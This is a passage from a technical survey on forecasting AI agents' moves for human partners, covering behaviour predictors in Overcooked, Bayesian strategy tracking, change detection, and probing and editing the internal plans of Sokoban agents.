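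Suppose the agent has three possible plans for its next two moves: left then up, with probability 0.35; left then down, with probability 0.25; and up then left, with probability 0.40. The most likely first move is left, at 0.60. The most likely second move is also left, at 0.40, compared with 0.35 for up and 0.25 for down. Predicting the most likely move at each step separately therefore gives "left, left", which is not one of the plans.

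This cannot happen with only two plans, because the forecast follows the more probable one at every step where they differ. It requires a third possibility, such as a pause. If, in the ring kitchen, the upper route has probability 0.40, the lower route 0.35, and a one-step wait followed by the lower route 0.25, the step-by-step forecast is "up, right, right", which leads into the central counter. Wang and colleagues drew their forecasts as a trail of arrows on the kitchen floor, so in a case like this a person would see a path that the agent never takes.

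One remedy is to predict the second action given the first. In the example with three plans, the predictor would choose left, calculate the probability of up given left as 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, and output "left, up". That is a real plan, but not the most probable one. Finding the most probable plan requires comparing whole sequences, which is feasible with 216 of them. Estimating the strategy also avoids the problem, because once the predictor has chosen the upper route, all the actions it shows come from that route.

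### Accuracy with machines and with people

Wang and colleagues built predictors for two kinds of agent. The self-play agent had trained only with copies of itself, while the fictitious co-play (FCP) agent had trained with a varied group of partners and cooperates better with strangers. The researchers measured the share of individual actions that each predictor got right, first in recorded games with AI partners that had played no part in its training, then in games with people:

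| Layout | Self-play agent, AI partners | Self-play agent, people | FCP agent, AI partners | FCP agent, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79.4% | 82.3% | 89.5% | 86.6% |
| Double Rings | 70.9% | 61.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
| Double Counters | 73.7% | 65.8% | 85.4% | 76.5% |
| Matrix | 76.1% | 60.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Clear Division | 73.4% | 77.9% | 91.4% | 83.1% |

Accuracy was lower with people in seven of the ten comparisons, although the paper's text gives the number as eight. The largest drop, from 76 to 60 percent, was for the self-play agent in Matrix, a complicated layout with several reasonable ways to share the work.

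These figures are for single actions, but a route forecast is right only if several actions in a row are right. If each figure is an average over the three predicted steps, then in Matrix at most 60 percent of the forecasts for the self-play agent were right at all three steps, and the share could be much lower. In Coordination Ring, the share would be between 47 and 82 percent. Guessing among six actions at random would be right 17 percent of the time, so the predictors clearly learned something. A stricter test would compare them with a simple rule, such as "the agent will repeat its last move", which may do well in long corridors, but the published table doesn't include one.

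Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why predictions are less accurate when the agent plays with people. People play in more varied ways than trained agents, so they lead the agent into situations that were missing from the training data. They also act more randomly, which makes the agent harder to predict because its actions depend on theirs. For example, if the agent turns left or right depending on where the person steps, and no one can predict that step more than 70 percent of the time, then no one can predict the agent's turn more often than that either. Predicting the agent therefore partly requires predicting the person, even though the predictor's training data included no people.

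The table supports this only in part. In Clear Division, the cooks' routes hardly cross, so the person should make little difference. Accuracy there held up for the self-play agent but fell by eight points for the FCP agent. Training on some games with people would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar situations, since more data can reduce that part but not the part caused by randomness.

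### When the person reacts to the forecast

The partners in the training games couldn't see forecasts, so the predictor has learned $P(y \mid H, s_n)$, the probability of the agent's next actions given the game so far. A person who sees a forecast may act on it, and the agent may react in turn. The predictor then needs to estimate $P(y \mid H, s_n, \hat{y})$, which also takes into account that the person has seen the forecast $\hat{y}$.

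This loop is stronger the more the agent reacts to people. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent's shortest path led downwards, but it went left because the person was in the way. In another, the self-play agent took the lower route even though the person was there, while the FCP agent would have taken the upper one. A person who acts on a forecast is more likely to make it wrong if the agent reacts to people than if it ignores them.

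A forecast can also come true because the person reacts to it. Suppose an agent in the ring waits to see which way the person sets off and then takes the other route. If the person picks a side at random, any forecast made beforehand will be right half the time. But if the person sees the forecast and avoids the named route nine times in ten, the forecast will be right nine times in ten, even if the predictor has learned nothing about the agent and names a route at random.

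Warnings have the opposite problem. Suppose the display forecasts that the two cooks will block each other at the top left corner, so the person goes the other way. The blockage never happens, and the forecast counts as an error even though it was useful. To measure accuracy fairly, researchers need games in which the predictor runs but the person cannot see its output. Wang and colleagues had some participants play without forecasts, but the published figures do not separate them from the participants who saw forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the loop.

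An engineer could record games with the display switched on and retrain the predictor with the displayed forecast as an extra input. But people react differently. Parekh and Losey describe partners who ignore a robot's behaviour, partners who match it and partners who do the opposite, and one person may change from one to another over time. Agents that adapt make prediction harder still. Ni, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming*, built an agent for a spaceship game that compares its partner's recent actions with a library of known policies and switches its own policy to suit the closest match. They note that people may also adjust to the changing agent, which makes it hard for the pair to settle into a stable way of working.

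### Naming the strategy from recent play

Instead of forecasting actions, a predictor can classify the agent's recent behaviour as one of the strategies on a list. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained a classifier of this kind on games by five teams of Overcooked agents. It reads the last 20 steps, including each cook's position, direction, held object and action. A small transformer condenses them into a vector $c_t$, and a last layer computes

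$$p_t = \text{softmax}(W c_t + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. The softmax function converts one score per team into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, each example carries the label of the team that produced it, and the classifier learns to give that team a high probability.

Sheng and Paleja use the result to train a new agent, which earns a bonus when its team starts to play more like a higher-scoring team. To tell a person which strategy an agent is following, an engineer could train the same classifier on that agent's games, using the strategies found by clustering as labels. The display could then show "upper route, 80 percent" instead of three arrows.

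Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, identify a partner's strategy by predicting its intentions. Their networks predict which of 44 intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. They train one network on all the recorded partners and a separate one on each cluster of similar partners. During a game, a program adds up how far each cluster network's predictions differ from the general network's and selects the cluster with the smallest total. The researchers also tried lists of 11 and 6 intentions and a version based on the six basic actions. Average scores were similar, but the more detailed lists did somewhat better, because a coarse list can make two strategies look the same. People can also read a prediction such as "will take an onion from the left pile" directly. Wang and colleagues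 say the agent's current goal would be better to display than the bare actions they used.

### Keeping a running belief

A classifier with a 20-step window loses whatever happened on the 21st step back. A Bayesian predictor instead keeps a belief $b_t(k)$, the probability that the agent is following strategy $k$, and revises it after every action:

$$b_t(k) = \frac{b_{t-1}(k)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_k)}{\sum_j b_{t-1}(j)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_j)}$$

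Each strategy gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the agent's action. Suppose two strategies start out equally probable, and each observed action is twice as likely under strategy 1 as under strategy 2. The odds in favour of strategy 1 double with each action, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

This calculation assumes that the agent never changes strategy. To allow for changes, the predictor can move part of the belief across before each update. If $h$ is the chance of a switch per step, the belief in strategy 1 becomes

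$$\tilde{b}_t(1) = (1-h)\,b_{t-1}(1) + h\,b_{t-1}(2)$$

and the update then uses $\tilde{b}_t$ in place of $b_{t-1}$. With a 10 percent chance of switching, the same evidence produces a more cautious belief:

| Actions observed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in strategy 1, no switching | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Belief in strategy 1, 10% chance of switching | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

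However long the agent keeps to strategy 1, the second belief never exceeds about 0.90, because the allowance for a switch cancels what each new action adds. A display set to show a strategy only when its probability exceeds 0.95 would therefore never show one. It would work only if the assumed chance of switching were below about 5 percent, or if each action were more than about three times as likely under one strategy as under the other. The 0.90 limit applies to the action just observed. Because the agent may switch before its next action, the probability that it will follow strategy 1 then cannot exceed about 0.82.

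In return, the predictor detects changes quickly. Without an allowance for switching, 20 steps of evidence for strategy 1 push the odds to about a million to one, and only another 20 steps of equally strong contrary evidence bring them back to even. With the 10 percent allowance, two contrary steps bring the belief in strategy 1 below one half.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses a closely related method called fixed share. After each update, the algorithm takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total belief and divides it equally among all the strategies. With two strategies, half of that fraction returns to the strategy it came from, so $\alpha = 0.2$ corresponds to a 10 percent chance of switching. To test the method, the researchers replaced the agent's partner with a different one halfway through a game. The version without sharing did not update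 its belief to match the new partner and earned less for the rest of the game. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), which covers agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, describes another variant in which beliefs gradually move back towards their starting values.

Assuming a constant chance of switching routes works badly in the ring kitchen. While the agent waits 20 steps for a soup, it acts the same under both routes, so its actions provide no evidence about which one it is following. The model still allows for a switch at every step, so the belief drifts from 0.90 back to 0.50. It would make more sense to allow a switch only when the agent begins a new trip, and to estimate from past trips how often it changes route.

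Past trips can also supply evidence before a branching point, where the current trip offers none, but only if the agent has habits. Suppose the agent has taken the upper route on eight of its last ten trips. The formula from ToMnet's simplest experiment, with two options instead of five and $\alpha = 1$, gives a probability of $(1+8)/(2+10)$, or 0.75, that the agent will take the upper route again, before it has moved.

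### Detecting a change

A predictor can also look for a change in strategy without first identifying the new one. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) introduced a widely used method that tracks the run length, the number of steps since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the prior probability of a drop is the hazard, $H$. If changes occur at random, once every $\lambda$ steps on average, the hazard is constant at $1/\lambda$. The 10 percent chance of switching in the example above corresponds to one change every ten steps on average.

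A simpler sign that an agent has changed its policy is that the predictor starts making more mistakes. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) uses a running estimate of the prediction error to detect the switch, then selects the most probable new policy from a fixed set. According to the paper, earlier methods looked for changes in reward, which works poorly when rewards are irregular. In Overcooked, for example, the reward arrives only when someone delivers a soup, which may be long after the agent has changed its route.

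Suppose a predictor is normally right 80 percent of the time but has been right only three times in the last ten steps. If its errors were independent, a result this poor would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand ten-step stretches. Real errors tend to cluster, for example while the two cooks are stuck in a corridor, so false alarms would be more common. A longer window reduces false alarms but delays the alarm. At five steps a second, even a ten-step window takes two seconds to fill.

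*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for detecting changes in a partner's behaviour, using a simulation of two robot arms that share a small workspace. One arm picks up and places an object. The other helps, competes for the object, gets in the way or hardly moves, and it switches from one of these behaviours to another once per run, without warning. The researchers counted it as a collision whenever the arms came dangerously close. After the switch, the arms averaged 2.34 collisions per run without detection and 1.11 with it, a fall of 52 percent.

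The methods differed greatly in speed. The researchers' own detector, which combines a running belief with recent observations and prediction errors, caught 85.7 percent of the changes within three steps, or 150 milliseconds. Bayesian changepoint detection caught 58.1 percent, and the slowest method caught 30.4 percent. Naik and colleagues report that every method caught all the changes within five steps. This is hard to reconcile with their figures for one of the slower methods, which took six or more steps in a quarter of cases. The average number of collisions was between 0.99 and 1.29 for all the detectors, so faster detection had little effect on safety. The detection rate also does not count false alarms, which would matter more to a person reading a display than to a robot that can adjust its path 20 times a second.

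The best signal of a change may depend on the task. In the robot simulation, the most useful signal was the error in predicting the other arm's actions, which rose 2.3-fold at a change. In Overcooked, where actions come from a short list, the part of the detector that looks back at recent steps contributed most.

### Strategies missing from the list

The probabilities in a Bayesian belief or a softmax classifier always add up to 1 over the known strategies, even if the agent is following none of them. Suppose the ring-kitchen agent waits in the corner, and the predictor includes only the strategies "upper" and "lower". The probability of waiting is 0.02 under the upper route and 0.01 under the lower. Waiting is very unlikely under both, but twice as likely under the upper route. As the agent stands still, the displayed probability that it is about to go up would therefore rise from 0.50 to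 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94.

Including an "unknown" option prevents this. It is the live counterpart of a separate category for leftover behaviour. If "unknown" gives each of the six actions a probability of 1/6 and has a starting belief of 0.10, with 0.45 for each of the two routes, the belief in "unknown" rises to 0.55 after the agent waits for one step and to 0.92 after two. When the agent follows a known route, that route usually gives its actions a much higher probability than 1/6, so the belief in "unknown" soon falls. The starting value controls how easily "unknown" becomes the leading option. An engineer can tune it on recorded games by leaving one known strategy off the list and checking whether the predictor reports it as unknown.

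Agents that model their opponents can respond poorly without such an option. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that if an opponent adds a strategy to the set an algorithm was built for, the algorithm responds poorly after most of the opponent's changes. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) tested this in a soccer game and a hunting game, where the opponent switched to an unfamiliar strategy in the 200th episode. A method that always chose from its library of known strategies failed to respond well, while two others detected the change quickly and eventually learned the best response. The experiment measured progress over whole episodes, but a person in the middle of a shift cannot wait for the predictor to learn a new strategy.

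An agent that only has to choose its own actions can often treat a new strategy as the most similar one it knows. Under the fixed-share method's mathematical guarantee, the agent should do no worse against the new strategy than if it had responded to that similar one. This guarantee doesn't protect a person reading a display. If the agent is waiting in the corner, the most similar known strategy may be "upper route", and a person who acts on that label will plan around a move the agent never makes. If the display shows "unknown" instead, the person can slow down and watch the agent.

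## Predicting from the agent's internal plans, activations and simulations

When an agent is waiting in a corner of the ring kitchen, a predictor that sees only its behaviour has little evidence of which way it will go. But the agent's network still computes an action at every step, and those computations may already indicate its route. Someone with access to the agent can read them, or can run a copy of the agent in a simulator and see which way it goes. Chung and colleagues compared the two methods on four kinds of trained agent, and later studies have examined the internals of one kind more closely.

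### Four agents and a box-pushing puzzle

The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The character cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. Levels can have several solutions, so a predictor that finds one cannot assume that the agent will follow it.

Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a world model, which is a learned simulator of the environment. Before each move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to try out sequences of moves in its world model. The search returns more often to moves that look promising, and MuZero makes the move that the search visited most. Thinker also tries out moves in a world model, but it learned how to do so by reinforcement learning instead of following a hand-written procedure.

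The other two agents choose their moves without a world model. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a network that has a memory and runs through its layers several times before each move. It solves more levels when it has extra time to compute, so its designers argued that it had learned to plan. The IMPALA agent, named after its training algorithm, had neither the memory nor the repeated passes in this study. Agents of this type usually do badly at puzzles that require planning.

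An agent's inner state consists of all the intermediate computations that lead to an action. Chung and colleagues gave their predictors only the parts that seemed most useful. For MuZero, this was the sequence of moves its search had visited most. For Thinker, it was every sequence the agent had tried, because it is hard to tell beforehand which one Thinker will follow. For DRC, it was the memory after each pass through its layers, and for IMPALA, it was the output of the last image-processing layer.

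They trained each agent for 25 million steps, then recorded up to 50,000 steps to train the predictors and another 10,000 to test them. The agents always took their most probable action, so random choices did not limit the forecasts' accuracy. Each predictor received the current state and the action the agent had just chosen, with or without the inner state, and forecast the next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

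### Plans help more than activations

With 50,000 training steps, the predictor for MuZero was right 40 percent of the time without the plan and 87 percent of the time with it. If errors were independent, accuracy per action would rise from about 83 to 97 percent. Thinker's plans improved predictions by a similar amount. Even a perfect reading of MuZero's plan can give a wrong forecast, because MuZero searches again before every move and the new search may lead to a different action.

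Using the agent's inner state improved action prediction only moderately for DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether it helped because the activations contained a plan or because they described the board in a form that a predictor learns from faster. The second explanation seems more likely for IMPALA, which shows no other sign of planning.

To test event prediction, they also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had the predictors forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored these forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted events that happened with the share of actual events that the predictor forecast, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Plans helped with MuZero and Thinker, but activations did not help with DRC and IMPALA, probably because a network trained only for reward can discard anything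 that does not affect reward. The researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole picture, including the blue square. When they gave the predictor the output of all three blocks of IMPALA's network instead of just the last one, event prediction improved slightly, probably because the earlier blocks still encoded the colour.

This is a problem for a human partner, who may care about events that the agent's reward ignores. A cook might want to know whether the agent is about to cross a wet patch of floor, even if the patch does not affect the number of soups. Chung and colleagues also warn that a false alarm, which forecasts an unsafe action the agent was never going to take, could lead someone to shut the agent down unnecessarily.

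### Running the agent in a simulator

A program that has both the policy and a world model can predict by running the agent forward. Starting from the real state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, it repeats two calculations:

$$\hat{s}_{t+k} = m(\hat{s}_{t+k-1}, \hat{a}_{t+k-1}), \qquad \hat{a}_{t+k} = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}_{t+k})$$

The world model $m$ produces the next situation, and the policy $\pi$ picks its most probable action there. For an agent with a memory, the program also has to copy the memory and update it at each simulated step.

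For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each agent, simulated five steps and gave the result to the predictor as extra input. They did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, because these agents search ahead at every simulated move, so a five-step simulation would need a world model that can run for ten steps. The simulation would also be slow. MuZero used 100 simulated steps for each search, so five simulated moves would take about 500.

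When the world model was accurate, the simulations predicted both actions and events better than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. The simulated agent uses the same policy in almost the same situations, so the simulated run closely matches what will happen. A plan reflects only the latest search, and the next search may change it.

The researchers then made the world models worse in three separate tests. First, they used a much smaller model, which sometimes showed a box passing through a wall and lost the blue square. Second, they randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves. The model could predict only one outcome for each action, so the character gradually faded from its pictures. Third, they displayed the character up to one step from its true position, and it vanished from the model's pictures.

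In these conditions, action forecasts based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. A planner can find a good move even when its model depicts the future poorly, as long as the model still predicts rewards and the value of positions reasonably well. A simulated agent has to choose its moves from what the model depicts. If that includes a half-faded character, which the agent never saw in training, it may choose a move that it would not make in the real game. Neither method was consistently better at forecasting events, perhaps because the faulty models often predicted the event itself incorrectly. The researchers trained only one agent of each type for these tests, compared with three in the main experiment, so small differences are uncertain.

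Sokoban has one player, so these results do not show how well the methods work with a human partner. In the ring kitchen, a model that predicts a single outcome might show a blurred person in both corridors at once, and the simulated agent would then react to something it has never seen. A model that draws separate samples would avoid this. It could also forecast how the agent will respond if the person takes either corridor, which a single stored plan does not reveal.

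Simulation also requires the world model to produce the same kind of input that the agent normally receives. Chung and colleagues considered this a serious obstacle for a self-driving car, where the model would have to generate realistic camera images.

### The plan in DRC's memory

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether DRC's activations contain a plan. The agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3 percent of unfamiliar levels. Its memory has three layers, each a grid the same size as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

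For each square, the researchers looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers for each were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers came from recordings of how each game continued.

To read the answers, they trained probes, which are small models that extract a stated piece of information from a network's activations. For a square at position $(x, y)$ with activations $g_{x,y}$, the probe computes a score for each answer $k$,

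$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g_{x,y}$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers and 32 numbers, the whole probe has only 160 weights. It is too simple to work out a solution to the puzzle, so a high score means that the information was already in the activations.

The table gives F1 scores for the four directions, using the second layer of the network. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the visible board:

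| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| One square of the visible board | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Activations at nine squares | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Nine squares of the visible board | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The activations at one square contain information about what will happen there later. But the comparison does not show that a probe would beat a good behaviour predictor, because such a predictor takes the whole board as input and can use a much larger network.

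The plan shows where the agent will go but little about when. Bush and colleagues gave larger probes the entire grid and trained them to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes that read the visible board. This may explain why DRC's activations were only moderately useful to Chung and colleagues, whose predictor had to put five moves in the right order. Their agent had also trained for only a tenth as long as Bush and colleagues' agent, whose plan was still harder to read after 50 million steps than at the end of training.

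A map of this kind suits a display because people can see the agent's route at a glance. In the ring kitchen, it would show arrows along the upper corridor and "never" along the lower one. The map could also help predict events that the agent's reward ignores. A separate program can find the wet patch on the floor and read the probe at that square, so the agent's network does not have to represent the patch. The reading would show whether the agent will step there, but not how soon.

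Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and probed it on the hardest standard levels. F1 was 0.86 for box pushes and 0.72 for the agent's own moves. The probe correctly predicted more than 90 percent of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. That figure covers only pushes that occurred, so it does not show how many predicted pushes never happened. A typical training level takes about 30 steps to solve, so on many levels the probe could predict pushes all the way to the end of the game. By comparison, the Overcooked predictor built by Wang and colleagues looked three steps ahead.

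### Editing the plan to test the reading

A probe can predict accurately from information that the agent doesn't use. Suppose the ring-kitchen agent usually takes the upper route when the person is in the lower corridor. A probe that had only learned to find the person's position in the activations would then predict the route well, but it would fail without warning whenever the agent chose its route for another reason. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

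Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's own weights to the activations at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

This raises the score for answer $k$. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. They wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. The edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the test with random numbers of similar size:

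| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between repetitions, so the difference between the paired rows matters more than the success rate alone. That difference is large everywhere except for box routes in the first layer.

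Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, trying to change single moves on ordinary difficult levels. They used a more precise edit, which makes the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

Here $p$ contains the probe's weights for the desired direction. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The box moved as instructed in 49 percent of cases. Many of the failed instructions would have left a box stuck against a wall. The rate rose to 83 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the agent's own moves, the corresponding rates were 7 and 21 percent.

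The probe for the agent's moves is therefore much better for predicting them than for changing them. The figures in the study by Bush and colleagues were probably higher, at 90 to 99 percent, because its levels offered two clear routes and allowed the researchers to edit many squares of one route at once. On ordinary levels, the agent mostly walks wherever the planned pushes require, so changing the planned walk alone has little effect.

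*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied the same network further and found that the plan can be read without a probe. The network's output grids have 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the planned paths. For example, a high value in one of these channels means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58 percent, whereas erasing the other 37 reduced it by 11 percent. Directly editing the channels redirected boxes in 86 percent of cases and the agent in 53 percent. The researchers concluded that the earlier probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

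Correlation may be good enough for a display in a kitchen that never changes. Evidence from edits matters more when the agent will work with new partners or in new layouts, where accidental correlations are likely to fail. Editing could also be used to steer the agent. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could hold the agent to one of two equally good plans. The two routes in the ring kitchen are also equally good, so a system might be able to announce "upper route" and then make the agent take it.

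### When the agent revises its plan

A plan that influences an agent's actions can still change. In one level shown by Bush and colleagues, the decoded plan first sent a box down a short corridor, which would have left the agent unable to reach another box. After a few more passes through the network, the plan switched to a longer route. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target before redirecting one of them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate.

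In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how these changes happen. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one displaced the other within two steps.

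A forecast can therefore be wrong even though the probe read the plan correctly at the time. In the ring kitchen, a person who acted on an early reading of "upper route" could enter the lower corridor and meet the agent there. The published scores don't fully show this problem because the 2024 probe tests left out the first five steps of every game, when the plan was still forming. Showing a route only after several successive readings agree would be a simple precaution, but it would leave the person less time to use the forecast.

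The agent's behaviour can also show that the plan is unfinished. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these circles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. F1 for the planned box pushes was 0.51 when a circle began, compared with 0.68 at the same step of games without one, and the plan improved faster during the circle. When they gave the agent six steps to compute before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time to compute. An outside observer would see only aimless movement, like the wandering of the trained agent in the StarCraft II study, but a display connected to the network could show that the agent is still planning.

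The path channels also provide some of the missing timing information. Some accurately predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others do so further ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel stores it. A display could use this difference between channels to separate what the agent will do soon from what it will do later.

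### Other games and robots

DRC suits this kind of research unusually well because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found a readable plan in a Sokoban agent that used a common image-processing network and had no memory. The agent's planned box pushes became clearer over roughly the first ten of the network's 24 blocks, and its planned moves over roughly the first 16.

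The results were weaker for a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. The original probe for the agent's moves found little. A version limited to the next 16 steps worked better, but the agent kept changing large parts of its plan. A shared kitchen may be more like Mini PacMan than Sokoban, because the agent isn't the only one moving.

Larger agents are harder to interpret. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that beat the two highest-rated human players of an online war game. They examined its 56 attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input the network combines. Most had no clear meaning, and many seemed to change function when the situation in the game changed, for example at first contact with the enemy. But one head followed the likely position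 of the opponent's hidden base. After first contact but before the agent had seen the base, this head pointed to the correct patch of the map on 32 percent of turns, and to that patch or a neighbouring one on 79 percent, compared with 1.6 and 12 percent for random guessing. A human ally could use this to guess where the agent might attack, but the researchers did not test whether the agent's moves depend on this head.

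Probing can also help when engineers cannot access the agent's own network. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network on recorded behaviour in a grid world, without telling it which subgoals had produced that behaviour. Probes identified the current subgoal with about 50 percent accuracy from the network's middle layers, compared with 30 percent from its early layers. A subgoal is close to a strategy in the sense used here, so an engineer could train a network on an agent's games to predict its behaviour, then probe that network for the agent's strategy.

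Robotics researchers have begun similar work. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) looks inside OpenVLA, a network that controls robots from images and instructions, for a learned model of how actions change the scene. It compares probes on the network's middle layers with probes on its input. This comparison can show that the network has computed something new, but not that its actions depend on the result. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving networks for the car's plan and for their predictions about surrounding vehicles. Probing those predictions could help other drivers, since it might reveal that the car's plan relies on one of them braking.

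Probes can read an agent's plan even when the plan is poor. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of a world model on PushT, a simulated object-pushing task. Probes read the state of the scene and the next action almost equally well from all four, but the versions' success rates at the task ranged from 49 to 93 percent. Results for longer sequences of actions are weaker outside Sokoban. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the best probes of a language model navigating a grid predicted its next action correctly 66 percent of the time, but its next five actions only 7 percent of the time.

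### Access, data and computing time

The methods differ most in what they require from the agent's owner. The amounts of data below are what the researchers used, and smaller amounts might be enough:

| Method | Access needed | Training data | Work for each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour predictor | Recordings of the agent | 496,000 steps in Overcooked | One run of the predictor |
| Reading an explicit plan | Search results, which only some agents produce | Up to 50,000 steps in Sokoban | One run of the predictor |
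| Probing activations | Activations at every step | About 107,000 steps in Sokoban | 160 multiplications per square |
| Simulation | A working copy of the policy and a world model | 25 million steps for the world model, then up to 50,000 for the predictor | Five runs of the policy and world model, then one of the predictor |

For an 8 by 8 board, a probe needs about 10,000 multiplications, which takes a modern processor far less than a millisecond. Simulation is slower, but the world model need not take much computation to train. Chung and colleagues trained theirs at the same time as the agents, on the same graphics processor. Training took about seven days for MuZero, three for Thinker, two for DRC and one for IMPALA. Training all the versions of the predictors that the researchers compared took about two more days for each agent.

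MuZero's long training time is a drawback for a team that wants a predictable agent. If the environment is easy to model, IMPALA with a simulator may be a better choice, because it gave better forecasts after a seventh of the training time. The team also has to consider how well each agent does the job. MuZero's extra training may be justified if the environment is hard to model, because explicit plans are more robust.

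Probes and simulators also differ in how they cope with updates to the agent. A probe fits the activations of one particular network, and Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every saved version of their agent. If a supplier updates the agent, the old probe may give wrong readings with no visible sign of error. A simulator can run the new policy immediately, as long as the new agent stays in situations like those the world model was trained on. A team that buys its agent may have access to neither the policy nor the activations, but the supplier could still run the probe or planner and send the team only the predicted route.

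## Language-model agents that state their plans

A supplier that reads a route from its agent's activations still has to turn the reading into a message. An agent built on a language model, a network trained to continue text, can write the message itself. Engineers turn such a model into an agent by letting it make tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to search the web, edit a file or book a flight.

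A language-model agent can list its steps in a stated plan before it starts. It may also write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before each action. Researchers can still probe its activations, as they did with the Sokoban agents.

The text an agent writes for its human partner also affects what the agent does, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. If $x$ is that text and $s$ is the current state, the next action comes from $\pi(a \mid s, x)$. A sentence such as "take the upper route" is therefore partly a forecast and partly an instruction. How well it predicts the agent's move depends on how strongly the network responds to it. If the agent takes the upper route with probability 0.95 whichever route it has written down, a partner cannot use the sentence to predict which way it will go.

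### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study, 248 people used an assistant running on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the actions one by one, do both, or do neither. After each planning stage, they answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

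The researchers had chosen three tasks with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The table covers the 127 people who could not edit, so everyone in it judged the same plans. Each range gives the results for the two groups, and the last column shows how often the assistant succeeded with no human involvement:

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
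| Currency exchange | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
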